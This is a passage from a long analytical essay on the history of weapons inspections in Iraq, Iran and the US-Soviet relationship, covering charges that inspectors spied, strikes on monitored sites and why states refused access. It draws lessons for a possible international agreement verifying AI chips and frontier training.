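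The attack, which the Pentagon called Operation Desert Fox, was officially meant to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes and its ability to threaten its neighbours. Defense Secretary William Cohen denied any attempt to destabilise the government. The defence analyst William Arkin obtained the target list, and his Washington Post article *Desert Fox Delivery* (1999) gave this breakdown from American military sources.

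| Category | Targets | Hit |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 | 24 |
| Command and control, including palaces, ministries and broadcasting | 20 | 18 |
| "Weapons security", meaning the services that guarded both weapons and Saddam | 18 | 18 |
| Weapons industry and research | 12 | 12 |
| Republican Guard, an elite army force | 9 | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 |
| Oil exports | 1 | 1 |

Only 12 of the 100 targets were places where Iraq might develop or make banned weapons, and most of those were missile facilities. The planners left out suspected chemical and biological factories. Cohen said this was because bombing them would have killed civilians. Arkin reported that the planners could not identify real weapons sites with the certainty their commander demanded. So the operation was only partly an attack on weapons programmes. Much of it was an attack on the government, and one of the main targets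 was the building where Saddam slept.

### What intelligence services took from the inspections

American officials have confirmed one spying operation. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, January 1999) reported that inspectors carried commercial radio scanners in 1996 and 1997 to record coded messages between Saddam's security services. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who then led UNSCOM, had approved the recording because those services were also hiding weapons. Early in 1997 he told members of the Security Council that the search might produce information useful for tracking Saddam himself.

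In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that sent the intercepts to its National Security Agency. Officials said Washington gave UNSCOM whatever concerned banned weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise the Iraqi government. They called this material a bonus and said it had proved of little value. American officials said they had replaced the scanners to protect the inspectors who carried them. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in August 1998, said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel aside to gain control, according to an article republished by the Global Policy Forum.

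The evidence for a second operation is less certain, but the operation is more damaging. UNSCOM had placed cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and from March 1996 relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside them. The antennas picked up ordinary military traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops, unrelated to banned weapons. UNSCOM's leaders had not agreed to this and, except for Butler's American deputy, did not know about it.

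Gellman relied on unnamed officials and on documents about the operation. Ekéus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. But spokesmen for four branches of the American government declined to repeat their earlier denials. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had done so without UNSCOM's knowledge. The hidden antennas therefore remain a well-supported but unconfirmed allegation. If the story is true, the relay stations performed a secret function alongside their agreed one, which makes them a precedent for the hidden switch that a government might fear in an AI chip.

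The evidence for other charges is weaker. Coe and Vaynman cite reports that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Russian, Chinese and UN officials suggested that Butler had shaped his December report to suit Washington, which he denied. He also denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States, but associates told Gellman that he privately worried he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers".

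### Whether the inspectors' files guided the bombs

Arkin made the most specific claim, writing that the folders UNSCOM had compiled on individual buildings for its own searches became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used in December. He based this on the target list and on conversations with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. The list included the barracks of particular battalions of Saddam's guards and sites that American planners had not known about in 1991. UNSCOM's cameras monitored all the suspected missile facilities, and inspectors had recorded which machines Iraq would be unable to replace.

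The government admitted less than that. It confirmed the radio interception but said the extra material had been of little value, which is evidence against the claim. Some of the detail could have come from satellites, defectors or other spies.

Inspectors' knowledge could have reached the people planning the bombing without any secret operation. According to Gellman, a senior American official told reporters that Americans on the teams worked only for UNSCOM but that Washington debriefed them afterwards. Inspection data therefore very likely helped planners choose some of the targets. Arkin's stronger claim, that UNSCOM's folders were the basis of the targeting, depends on sources he did not name. The evidence does not show that anyone set up the inspections in 1991 to collect targets.

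Iraq had said for years that foreign powers were using the inspections to spy, and it was partly right. The complaint was easy to dismiss because Iraqi officials were deceiving the inspectors at the same time. The affair also damaged monitoring. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and no UN inspector looked for banned weapons there for almost four years.

### What Saddam told his advisers

The recordings show Saddam becoming more convinced that sanctions would stay whatever Iraq did. In August 1991 he complained that he had given up his weapons and got nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread". In late 1995 and 1996 he told advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Shortly before the bombing in 1998 he said that Iraq had met 95 percent of the demands and might spend ten years on the rest without result. He assured the same meeting that no weapons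 remained, "not even one screw", because he feared his own colleagues might not believe it.

Albright's speech and the Iraq Liberation Act suggest that he read American policy correctly, at least from 1997. Before then, it was less clear whether compliance would bring sanctions relief. France and Russia wanted to lift sanctions in stages as a reward for partial compliance, and in November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in the hope of immediate relief. *Sanctions with Inspectors* treats this as a failure of assurance, because Iraq's leaders believed the threats but not the promise that compliance would end them.

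Iraq's leaders also feared attack. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz thought that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack, which helps to explain why Iraq disclosed only what it believed the inspectors already knew. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 while it was under IAEA safeguards (the agency's system of accounting and inspection for civilian nuclear material), so Iraqi officials had already seen that accepting inspectors did not prevent an air strike.

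Fear of a coup grew after 1995. Coe and Vaynman report that Saddam and senior officials privately discussed whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the government. The CIA's review found that Iraqi leaders saw the new investigation of palaces and security services as proof that weapons were a pretext for overthrowing them.

A rival explanation, popular after the invasion, is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. *Beware of Dog*, a student essay, finds this plausible based on Saddam's interviews with the FBI after his capture. *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new evidence for it in the captured records. Coe and Vaynman reject it, arguing that investigators misread concern about the government's safety as an attempt to deter Iran. The recordings deserve more weight than the interviews, because a prisoner has reasons to present his past decisions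 as strategic. Still, leaders can have several motives at once, and Iran may have mattered more in some years than in others.

Sources also disagree about whether Saddam intended to resume his weapons programmes. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. *Sanctions with Inspectors* holds that by 1993 Saddam had given up on rebuilding them. If the Survey Group was right, Washington was mistaken about the weapons but had a reason to want monitoring to continue after sanctions.

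### The inspectors' return and the invasion

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC's inspectors until November 2002, just after the Council passed Resolution 1441 demanding full cooperation and while American forces were gathering nearby. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, later recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people for the inspectors to interview.

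The inspectors found little. They ordered the destruction of missiles that could fly about 30 kilometres beyond the limit. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* also mentions a litre or less of an ingredient for mustard gas. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 biological bombs in 1991. Workers now dug up the remains of 104, which, with the 24 UNSCOM had found earlier, accounted for 128. In January 2003, according to MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), Blix said that Iraq had on the whole cooperated "rather well" and that his inspectors had not claimed in their reports that banned weapons remained.

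Braut-Hegghammer found in the captured records that Iraqi officials were still divided during these months over what to disclose and what to deny. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) suggests that Saddam, knowing he did not have the weapons, assumed the Americans knew it too. If so, he would have had reason to see their demands for more evidence as a pretext. In February 2003 an Iraqi official told Blix that "this war is going to happen" whatever either of them did. The invasion began the next month, and the searchers who followed the troops found no stocks of the weapons.

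### Whether inspections led to war or delayed it

On one reading, the inspections were a step toward war. This fits the events of 1998 fairly well, because Iraq refused access, inspectors reported the refusal, and bombing followed within a day. It also fits some of the thinking in Washington in 2002. The Wisconsin Project's 2002 article *Iraq* describes supporters of war who wanted inspections because they expected them to fail and so provide a "triggering event". The threats that brought the inspectors back also created pressure to act. In January 2003 National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice told President George W. Bush that he had to follow through, and the Pentagon warned that troops could not wait in the region through the summer.

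The other reading is that Washington had already decided to remove Saddam and the inspections were an obstacle. The United States worked to overthrow him through the 1990s. American and British aircraft kept striking Iraqi air defences after the inspectors left, so the use of force did not depend on monitoring. In July 2002, four months before inspectors returned, Rice told the diplomat Richard Haass that Bush had made up his mind about Iraq.

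Some people who wanted Saddam removed saw his invitation to the inspectors as a setback. Brookings' *Escaping the Inspections Trap*, written in late 2002, warned that he would cooperate just enough to avoid giving Washington a clear violation. The inspectors' findings in early 2003 weakened the argument for war.

The second reading explains the invasion better, because Bush said privately in March 2003 that American troops would go in even if Saddam left. The threat may at first have been a sincere attempt to disarm Saddam, since Bush said early in 2002 that Saddam might change if he feared being overthrown. It is harder to say how long the inspections delayed the war, because the military build-up in Kuwait was still under way in February 2003.

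The evidence from 1998 is more mixed. Iraq's obstruction gave the United States and Britain an occasion to attack, and inspections probably supplied some of the targets. But the order to attack came before the report that was supposed to justify it, and the two governments chose targets to weaken Saddam's rule.

Scholars still dispute whether more openness could have saved Saddam. Coe and Vaynman argue that sufficiently thorough inspections would have satisfied Washington and prevented the war. *Sanctions with Inspectors* concludes that by 2002 nothing Saddam did would have been enough. Openness had a better chance of working in the early 1990s, when a full declaration would have helped France and Russia argue for ending the sanctions. By 2003 it had almost no chance. The last American ultimatum, 48 hours before the invasion, demanded that Saddam leave the country, and no inspection could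 have met that demand.

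## Iran, 2003 to 2026: safeguarded sites that were bombed

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed uranium plants that IAEA inspectors had visited about two weeks earlier. Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged sites since. In November 2026 its ambassador asked the agency's board what purpose such visits could serve other than preparing another attack. Iran's experience is more relevant than Iraq's to a state considering an AI agreement, because Iran accepted inspectors in peacetime, as a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), while Iraq accepted them as a condition of a cease-fire.

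### How access widened and then narrowed

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA has been in force since 1974 and centres on declared nuclear sites. The Additional Protocol, which is optional, gives the agency more information and lets inspectors visit other places. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, according to IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi's September 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

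Inspectors monitored Iran most closely under the nuclear deal of July 2015, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. From 16 January 2016 Iran applied the protocol again, and inspectors could ask to enter the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow on any day. They tracked uranium from the ore onwards and monitored the production of parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

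President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. Exactly a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step, and on 23 February 2021 it gave up the rest, including the protocol. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, mentions Israeli attacks on Iranian scientists and facilities as part of the background to these decisions. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the deal.

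Ordinary inspections continued, and according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors were at Natanz on 27 May 2025 and at Fordow on 28 May. They had measured all the uranium gas that the two sites had recently enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent needed for a bomb. But the agency had not seen the centrifuge workshops for more than four years, and Grossi reported that it would never be able to reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made. Inspectors therefore could not rule out a secret plant with uncounted centrifuges.

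### The report of 31 May 2025 and the attack of 13 June

Grossi sent the board two reports on 31 May 2025. The regular count put the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 408.6 kilograms, almost 50 percent more than in February. The other report, also called *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), reviewed old questions at the board's request. It concluded that three undeclared places had been part of an organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had cleaned up sites and failed to explain the nuclear material there.

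The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* noted that the review had found little new information and no credible sign that such a programme was still running. Washington and Tehran were negotiating at the time, and the association warned that a censure vote could end the talks and raise the risk of conflict.

On 12 June the board voted to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement and declared that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Israel attacked less than 24 hours later, as Rudaw noted, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By 24 June the attacks had hit seven facilities that held nuclear material and an unfinished reactor.

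Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei wrote that Western governments had used a biased report to draft the resolution, and that Israel had then used the resolution as a "final pretext" for war, Dawn reported. Grossi answered on CNN that the report contained nothing new and "could hardly be a basis for any military action", according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran nuclear report 'not new'* (2025). He later said he stood by the report and denied that it had given the attackers diplomatic cover, TRT World reported.

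One part of Baghaei's charge is wrong. He accused Grossi of obscuring the agency's lack of hard evidence of a current weapons effort and admitting it only after the bombing began, but the review of 31 May had already included much the same finding.

The order of events is also weaker evidence than it seems. On the day of the first strikes, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that he had ordered the operation in November 2024 and originally planned it for April 2025. Trump remarked the same day that his sixty-day deadline for a nuclear deal had just expired. Iran had been expecting an attack since before Netanyahu's order. In a letter to Grossi on 13 June, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, listed seven earlier Iranian letters of warning, the first from January 2023. The agency circulated the letter to all members at the request of Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA, in *Communication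 from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

The IAEA (2025) resolution cites five others since June 2020 that pressed Iran to cooperate. None of those five led anyone to bomb the enrichment plants, although none of them found Iran in breach.

So the decision to attack came first, as it had in Iraq in 1998. The vote may still have influenced the choice of day, and it probably made the attack easier to defend abroad. Iran also has a fair point about who arranged the vote, because the United States had promoted the resolution and bombed the sites ten days later. But when the board met on 23 June, the American representative justified the strikes as self-defence, not as a penalty for breaking safeguards.

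The regular count may have mattered more to the attackers than the review of old sites, because an accurate report on something a state is allowed to do can frighten a rival as much as evidence of cheating. The Government of Iran pointed out in its formal reply that the NPT does not forbid enrichment to 60 percent and that the agency was monitoring all of it. Both points are correct for the known plants. But every government on the board also learned from the count how fast the stock was growing and that Fordow was making more than 34 kilograms a month.

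### The charges of spying and leaking

Some Iranian politicians also made a more serious accusation, that inspectors had helped to pick the targets. Iran International reported that parliament accused the agency of giving Israel and the United States intelligence that helped them attack nuclear sites and key personnel. *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (Shafaq News, 2025) reports that an adviser to the speaker of parliament claimed Grossi had passed the names of nuclear scientists to Israel. *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (Iran International, 2025) quotes the lawmaker Mahmoud Nabavian as saying that guards found chips in inspectors' shoes at every visit.

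No Iranian official appears to have publicly produced a chip, a list of names or any other proof. Nabavian's story also seems odd, because if guards had found spying devices at every visit, Iran would have had good reason to display one and to stop the visits long before the war.

The IAEA has confirmed one incident, in which two inspectors took some pages of a questionnaire about Fordow's design to Vienna after an inspection on 14 May 2025. The pages described part of the plant's interior and should have stayed in the agency's office on the site. The IAEA called the removal an oversight, returned the pages on 26 May and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. American bombers struck Fordow less than four weeks after the pages were returned, and in August Iran barred the two inspectors. Iranian suspicion is understandable, but there is no evidence that anyone outside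 the agency saw the pages.

The IAEA complained in turn that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential papers, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*.

An attacker could learn a lot without spying. Grossi's regular report gave the number and type of centrifuges in each hall of the enrichment plants, and the enrichment level they were producing. Board members had the report from 31 May, and the agency released it to the public on 11 June, two days before the first strikes. In a letter of 13 June, Eslami complained about Grossi's public remark that it would take "very, very destructive force" to affect Iran's facilities. He thought Israel had misused the remark.

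The IAEA's reporting showed Israel which halls at Natanz mattered most, although the site's location had been public for two decades. Nothing comparable to the eavesdropping through UNSCOM has come out about the IAEA in Iran, and the charge of deliberate spying remains unproven. The narrower complaint, that the agency's normal reporting was useful to an attacker, is reasonable.

### From the first war to the second

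The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw its staff for their safety. The last team left on 4 July. Both the agency and Iran describe the withdrawal as the agency's decision, although the Stimson Center writes that Iran expelled the inspectors. Iranian hostility played a part, since diplomats worried about what might happen to inspectors after the accusations in parliament and the press.

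On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency until its Supreme National Security Council was satisfied that conditions, including the safety of its nuclear sites, had been met. In August Iran sent the agency a draft of new terms. Inspectors would have to request each visit to an undamaged site separately. For the damaged sites, Iran would write a report before negotiating access. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement, but offered to discuss inspection methods that took account of Iran's security.

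Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency reached an arrangement in Cairo in September 2025, but reports conflict on whether it covered the bombed sites. According to *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect*, an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, it did not, while JNS, a Jewish news agency, reported that it did. Inspectors never got into any of those sites.

Britain, France and Germany then restored UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted, and Ali Larijani, then a senior Iranian security official, declared the arrangement void. Iran International reported that Iran repeated this in November 2025, after the board demanded information about the bombed sites and the uranium.

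Iran's conduct was milder than its language. On 19 November Grossi told the board that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The next day Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said that Iran had approved every request to visit an undamaged site (*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, 2025). He cited contamination and the threat of new attacks as the reasons for keeping people away from the damaged ones.

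In mid-February 2026 Grossi advised American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva on how to verify an agreement. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. All inspections in the country stopped until the first week of June, when they resumed only at the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. Iran has now been attacked twice during negotiations, both times while still admitting inspectors to some of its sites.

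### Whether the sites were bombed again, and whether the war is over

News reports differ on what happened to Iran's nuclear sites in the second war. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that all three main sites, Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, were struck again after 28 February. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* also describes new strikes on nuclear sites. But Murphy's Reuters report, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), dates the bombing of the sites that inspectors want to see to June 2025 and mentions no later strikes on them.

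Grossi told the board on 2 March that he had no indication of damage to any nuclear facility (IAEA, 2026). But the war was only three days old, and Iran's nuclear regulator was not answering the agency's calls. By June, Iran was saying that Natanz had been hit again. Israel replied that it was "not aware of a strike", which falls short of a denial and leaves open whether the United States had bombed the site. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV counts 17 American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities in all (*Iran demands 'zero-tolerance' on nuclear strikes*, 2026).

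A second strike on Natanz is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and the evidence for new strikes on Fordow and Isfahan is weaker. Whether these strikes happened makes little difference to the inspection dispute, because Iran had closed all three sites to inspectors before the second war began.

The United States and Iran signed an initial deal in their peace talks in June 2026, The National reported. Vice-President J.D. Vance announced that inspectors would return, and Grossi said of their visit to the enrichment sites that "this is going to happen". Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that Iran would decide this only in a final agreement, once the other side had ended all sanctions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

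The United States and Iran still had no final agreement in the second half of November. American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, citing NBC News, described almost daily exchanges of fire that neither government usually announces. The situation is more accurately called an interim deal with low-level fighting, although Trump has at times spoken of the war as finished.

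### What Iran told the board in November 2026

The four Western governments on the board increased the pressure in September 2026 by proposing a resolution to report Iran's breach to the UN Security Council, a step the board had put off for over a year. Farrey (2026) presented their case in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, and the board adopted the resolution. In November the four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and repeated Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out.

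Najafi answered at the same November meeting, in a speech that the Iranian news site Javan Online reported at length in Persian. He asked why anyone would gather information about the attacked facilities except to prepare new attacks on them. He also asked which country would hand its most sensitive information to the other side after being attacked during negotiations. As evidence of the danger, he cited continuing American threats and a US reward of several million dollars for information about Iran's nuclear scientists, staff and equipment.

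He did not rule out inspections entirely. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* reports that he promised to judge each request on its own and claimed that Iran had a right, which it had not yet used, to suspend safeguards.

Gharibabadi had raised a slightly different fear on 15 November, suggesting that the agency probably wanted to measure how well American weapons had worked. Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how much damage the bombs did underground. Inspectors who entered the halls could reveal it without spying, because they would report what they found to the board, where the United States has a seat. Washington could then decide whether to bomb again.

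The missing uranium shows the same difficulty more clearly. On 13 June 2025, with the attack under way, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied the same day, correctly, that Iran was legally required to declare any material it moved. But declaring the uranium's new location would have revealed it to the board, whose members included a government about to join the bombing. A state that had scattered its AI chips under threat of attack would have the same reason not to disclose their location.

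The agency last reported 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent at the bombed sites, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In March 2026 Grossi thought about half was probably still in tunnels near Isfahan. In June he told the board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge, meaning it could no longer trace the material from its last measurement (IAEA, 2026).

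The sincerity of Iran's leaders is harder to judge than that of Iraq's, because nobody has captured recordings of the Iranians' meetings. Their fear of attack is surely real. They wrote about it for more than two years before June 2025, and Iran was then attacked twice. That fear is also consistent with their decision in autumn 2025 to open the undamaged sites and keep the bombed ones shut.

But fear of attack does not explain everything. Iranian officials have at various times set other conditions for access, such as an end to sanctions. On 29 November Eslami added that the agency must first condemn the strikes, JNS reported. These demands are consistent with bargaining. Laura Rockwood, a former legal adviser on safeguards at the agency, told The National that Iran might be delaying as a bargaining tactic or to divert some of the uranium. A government would keep inspectors out whether it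 was hiding uranium to protect it from attack or to build a bomb, and it might start with the first aim and later adopt the second.

The complaint about the lack of condemnation has some basis. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* quotes Najafi as saying that the board and the agency's General Conference passed nearly ten resolutions after Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, but that this time there had been "deadly silence". "Silence" is too strong a word for Grossi's response. On 13 June 2025 he reminded the board of past resolutions that called such attacks a violation of the UN Charter, and he said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He did not condemn Israel or the United States by name.

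In a joint statement with Iran, Russia and China argued that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. China's support for the statement is somewhat relevant to AI because China would be one of the two main parties to any agreement on frontier training.

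### Under safeguards, but not at the peak of monitoring

A government that wants to refuse monitors can point to Iran and argue that safeguards protect nobody. Inspectors were counting uranium at Fordow in late May 2025, and the plant was attacked in June. Their presence did not deter the attack, and their reports were at least somewhat useful to those who planned it.

A government that favours monitoring can argue that the loss of monitoring exposed Iran to attack, and that Tehran was partly responsible for the danger. Nobody bombed the enrichment plants between January 2016 and February 2021, when inspectors had their widest access. The bombing came after four years of reduced access, when the agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had.

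The second argument is stronger than it may seem to Iranians, but monitoring is hard to separate from everything else that changed. The deal that admitted the inspectors also limited enrichment. When it broke down, Iran reduced inspectors' access and built up its uranium stockpile in the same years, so the attackers may have been reacting to the uranium and might have attacked a stockpile of that size even if it had been fully monitored. Netanyahu's government had opposed the deal even when Iran was complying with it.

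Iran also faced coercion during the years of close monitoring. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while the agency was still confirming Iran's compliance. Najafi often cites the agency's 16 consecutive favourable reports. Iran lost the deal's benefits despite them, which weakens the argument that governments will be rewarded for openness. The sanctions were economic denial rather than force, but they preceded the cuts in access and helped cause them.

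The strikes also deprived the attackers of information. Before them, the agency could report, to within a few kilograms, how much uranium enriched to 60 percent Iran had and which plants had made it. Since then, it has had to rely largely on satellite pictures for the damaged sites. As of late October 2026, these showed no attempt to rebuild, but they cannot show what is inside a sealed tunnel.

Shortly before the first war, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. Iran called off the visit when Israel attacked on 13 June. By September 2026 it had still not told the agency exactly where the plant was.

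## The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia: inspections refused, accepted and suspended

The United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, whereas Iraq and Iran faced governments that could bomb them at little risk. The US-Soviet case is therefore the closest match to an AI agreement between the United States and China. For four decades Soviet leaders refused nuclear inspections on their territory, calling them espionage. They accepted inspections in 1987, and inspectors from both countries kept visiting until 2020, apart from a short gap. Russia barred inspections in 2022. Neither country ever attacked the other's nuclear sites.

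### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan for controlling them to a UN commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would license and inspect nuclear work, and states that broke the rules would face penalties. Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, relayed Baruch's list of offences to his own government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. The list included illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material and "wilful interference" with the authority's work, so a state could commit an offence just by obstructing inspectors.

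Baruch wanted the penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto action against itself, but he insisted that no veto should protect a violator. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who had applauded the speech privately called this clause unrealistic. The Soviet Union had few friends at the UN, and the veto was its only sure protection there. The plan explicitly made coercion the consequence of a bad report, so Soviet diplomats did not have to infer the connection.

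Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a rival proposal five days later. According to a history by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, he later rejected Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

The punishments were probably not the only obstacle. OSTI also recounts that a Soviet diplomat privately told Baruch's aide that Moscow was not interested in the proposals, and that the American embassy thought the Soviet Union would not abandon its own "gigantic atomic research project". Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Holloway 2020) describes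 how Molotov cabled Stalin in October with a plan to link the atomic talks to a wider UN debate on reducing arms. The Soviet objection to punishment may have been sincere, but Stalin was building a bomb and would have had to keep inspectors out even if the plan had contained no punishments.

### Open Skies and the U-2

In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an "open skies" plan at a conference in Geneva. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the plan would have let the United States and the Soviet Union fly over each other's nuclear facilities and launch pads. Eisenhower explained it to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at a buffet the same day. An American note of the talk, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), describes his reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the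 flights would do nothing for disarmament and would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had.

The United States soon flew over the Soviet Union anyway, in high-altitude U-2 spy planes. Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960. In *Summit Conference Statement*, Khrushchev (1960) correctly said that the plane had been gathering intelligence about military and industrial sites.

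The flight also damaged negotiations over inspections. Negotiators had narrowed their differences over a nuclear test ban that spring. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) says that a deal at the Paris summit in May had seemed possible until the Soviet Union shot down the plane. For years after, Khrushchev cited the U-2 whenever Americans assured him that inspectors would not spy.

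### Three inspections or seven

A test ban needed inspections because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1958 a conference of scientists from both sides proposed 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The West also wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. Part of the pressure for strict checks came from new American data suggesting that the scientists had been too optimistic. Burr and Montford note that the data turned out to be wrong.

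The Soviet Union usually offered three visits a year, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. The United States also lowered its figure, and Daley puts the positions in early 1963 at three for the Soviet Union and seven for the United States. According to Burr and Montford, President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider six or five if the two sides could settle how the inspections would work. That would have left them only two or three visits a year apart, but they also disagreed about where inspectors could go and what they could do there.

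Soviet leaders described the extra visits as spying, in public and in private. Time's *A Bang in Asia* quotes Khrushchev as saying, "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom." In spring 1963 the Soviet foreign ministry gave its ambassador in Washington a confidential message for Robert Kennedy, the president's brother. The message, published by the Office of the Historian as *Message From the Soviet Ministry of Foreign Affairs to the Soviet Ambassador*, calls two or three inspections "a substantial maximum" and objects to intelligence-gathering all over Soviet territory under cover of those visits. It compares the American demands to the U-2 flights and adds, "Such demands can only be made by the strong from the weak."

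On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of even two or three inspections. The American envoy, Harriman, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared a promise that the United States did not intend to spy to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, and Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

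But at the same meeting, Khrushchev offered to let Western inspectors watch railway junctions, airfields, ports and main roads for signs of a surprise attack, in return for Soviet inspectors in the West. When Harriman asked whether the inspections would also cover missile bases, Khrushchev said no. Coe and Vaynman add that the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959. Moscow therefore objected to having foreigners near its missiles, not to inspection as such.

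The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, so it needed no inspectors.

### What the archives show about Soviet beliefs

A conversation in July 1962, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, provides some of the best evidence of what Khrushchev believed. The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, was defending a plan to divide each country into zones and open more of them to inspection as disarmament advanced. Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans knew where they were, so they could easily arrange to inspect them all. Thompson concluded that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the United States wanted to locate his missiles, but that Khrushchev's desire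 to hide his relative weakness was probably more important.

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". American analysts had reached a similar view at the time. According to a top-secret 1963 paper that Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, the Soviets worried mainly that inspectors might learn the location of targets and so improve an American first strike on Soviet forces, and to a lesser extent that inspectors would be a rival source of authority on Soviet soil.

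In 1962, hiding weakness and avoiding attack were largely the same concern. If a country has few missiles and its enemy learns where they all are, the enemy can hope to destroy them before they are launched. The same information would have been much less dangerous to a country with ten times as many missiles.

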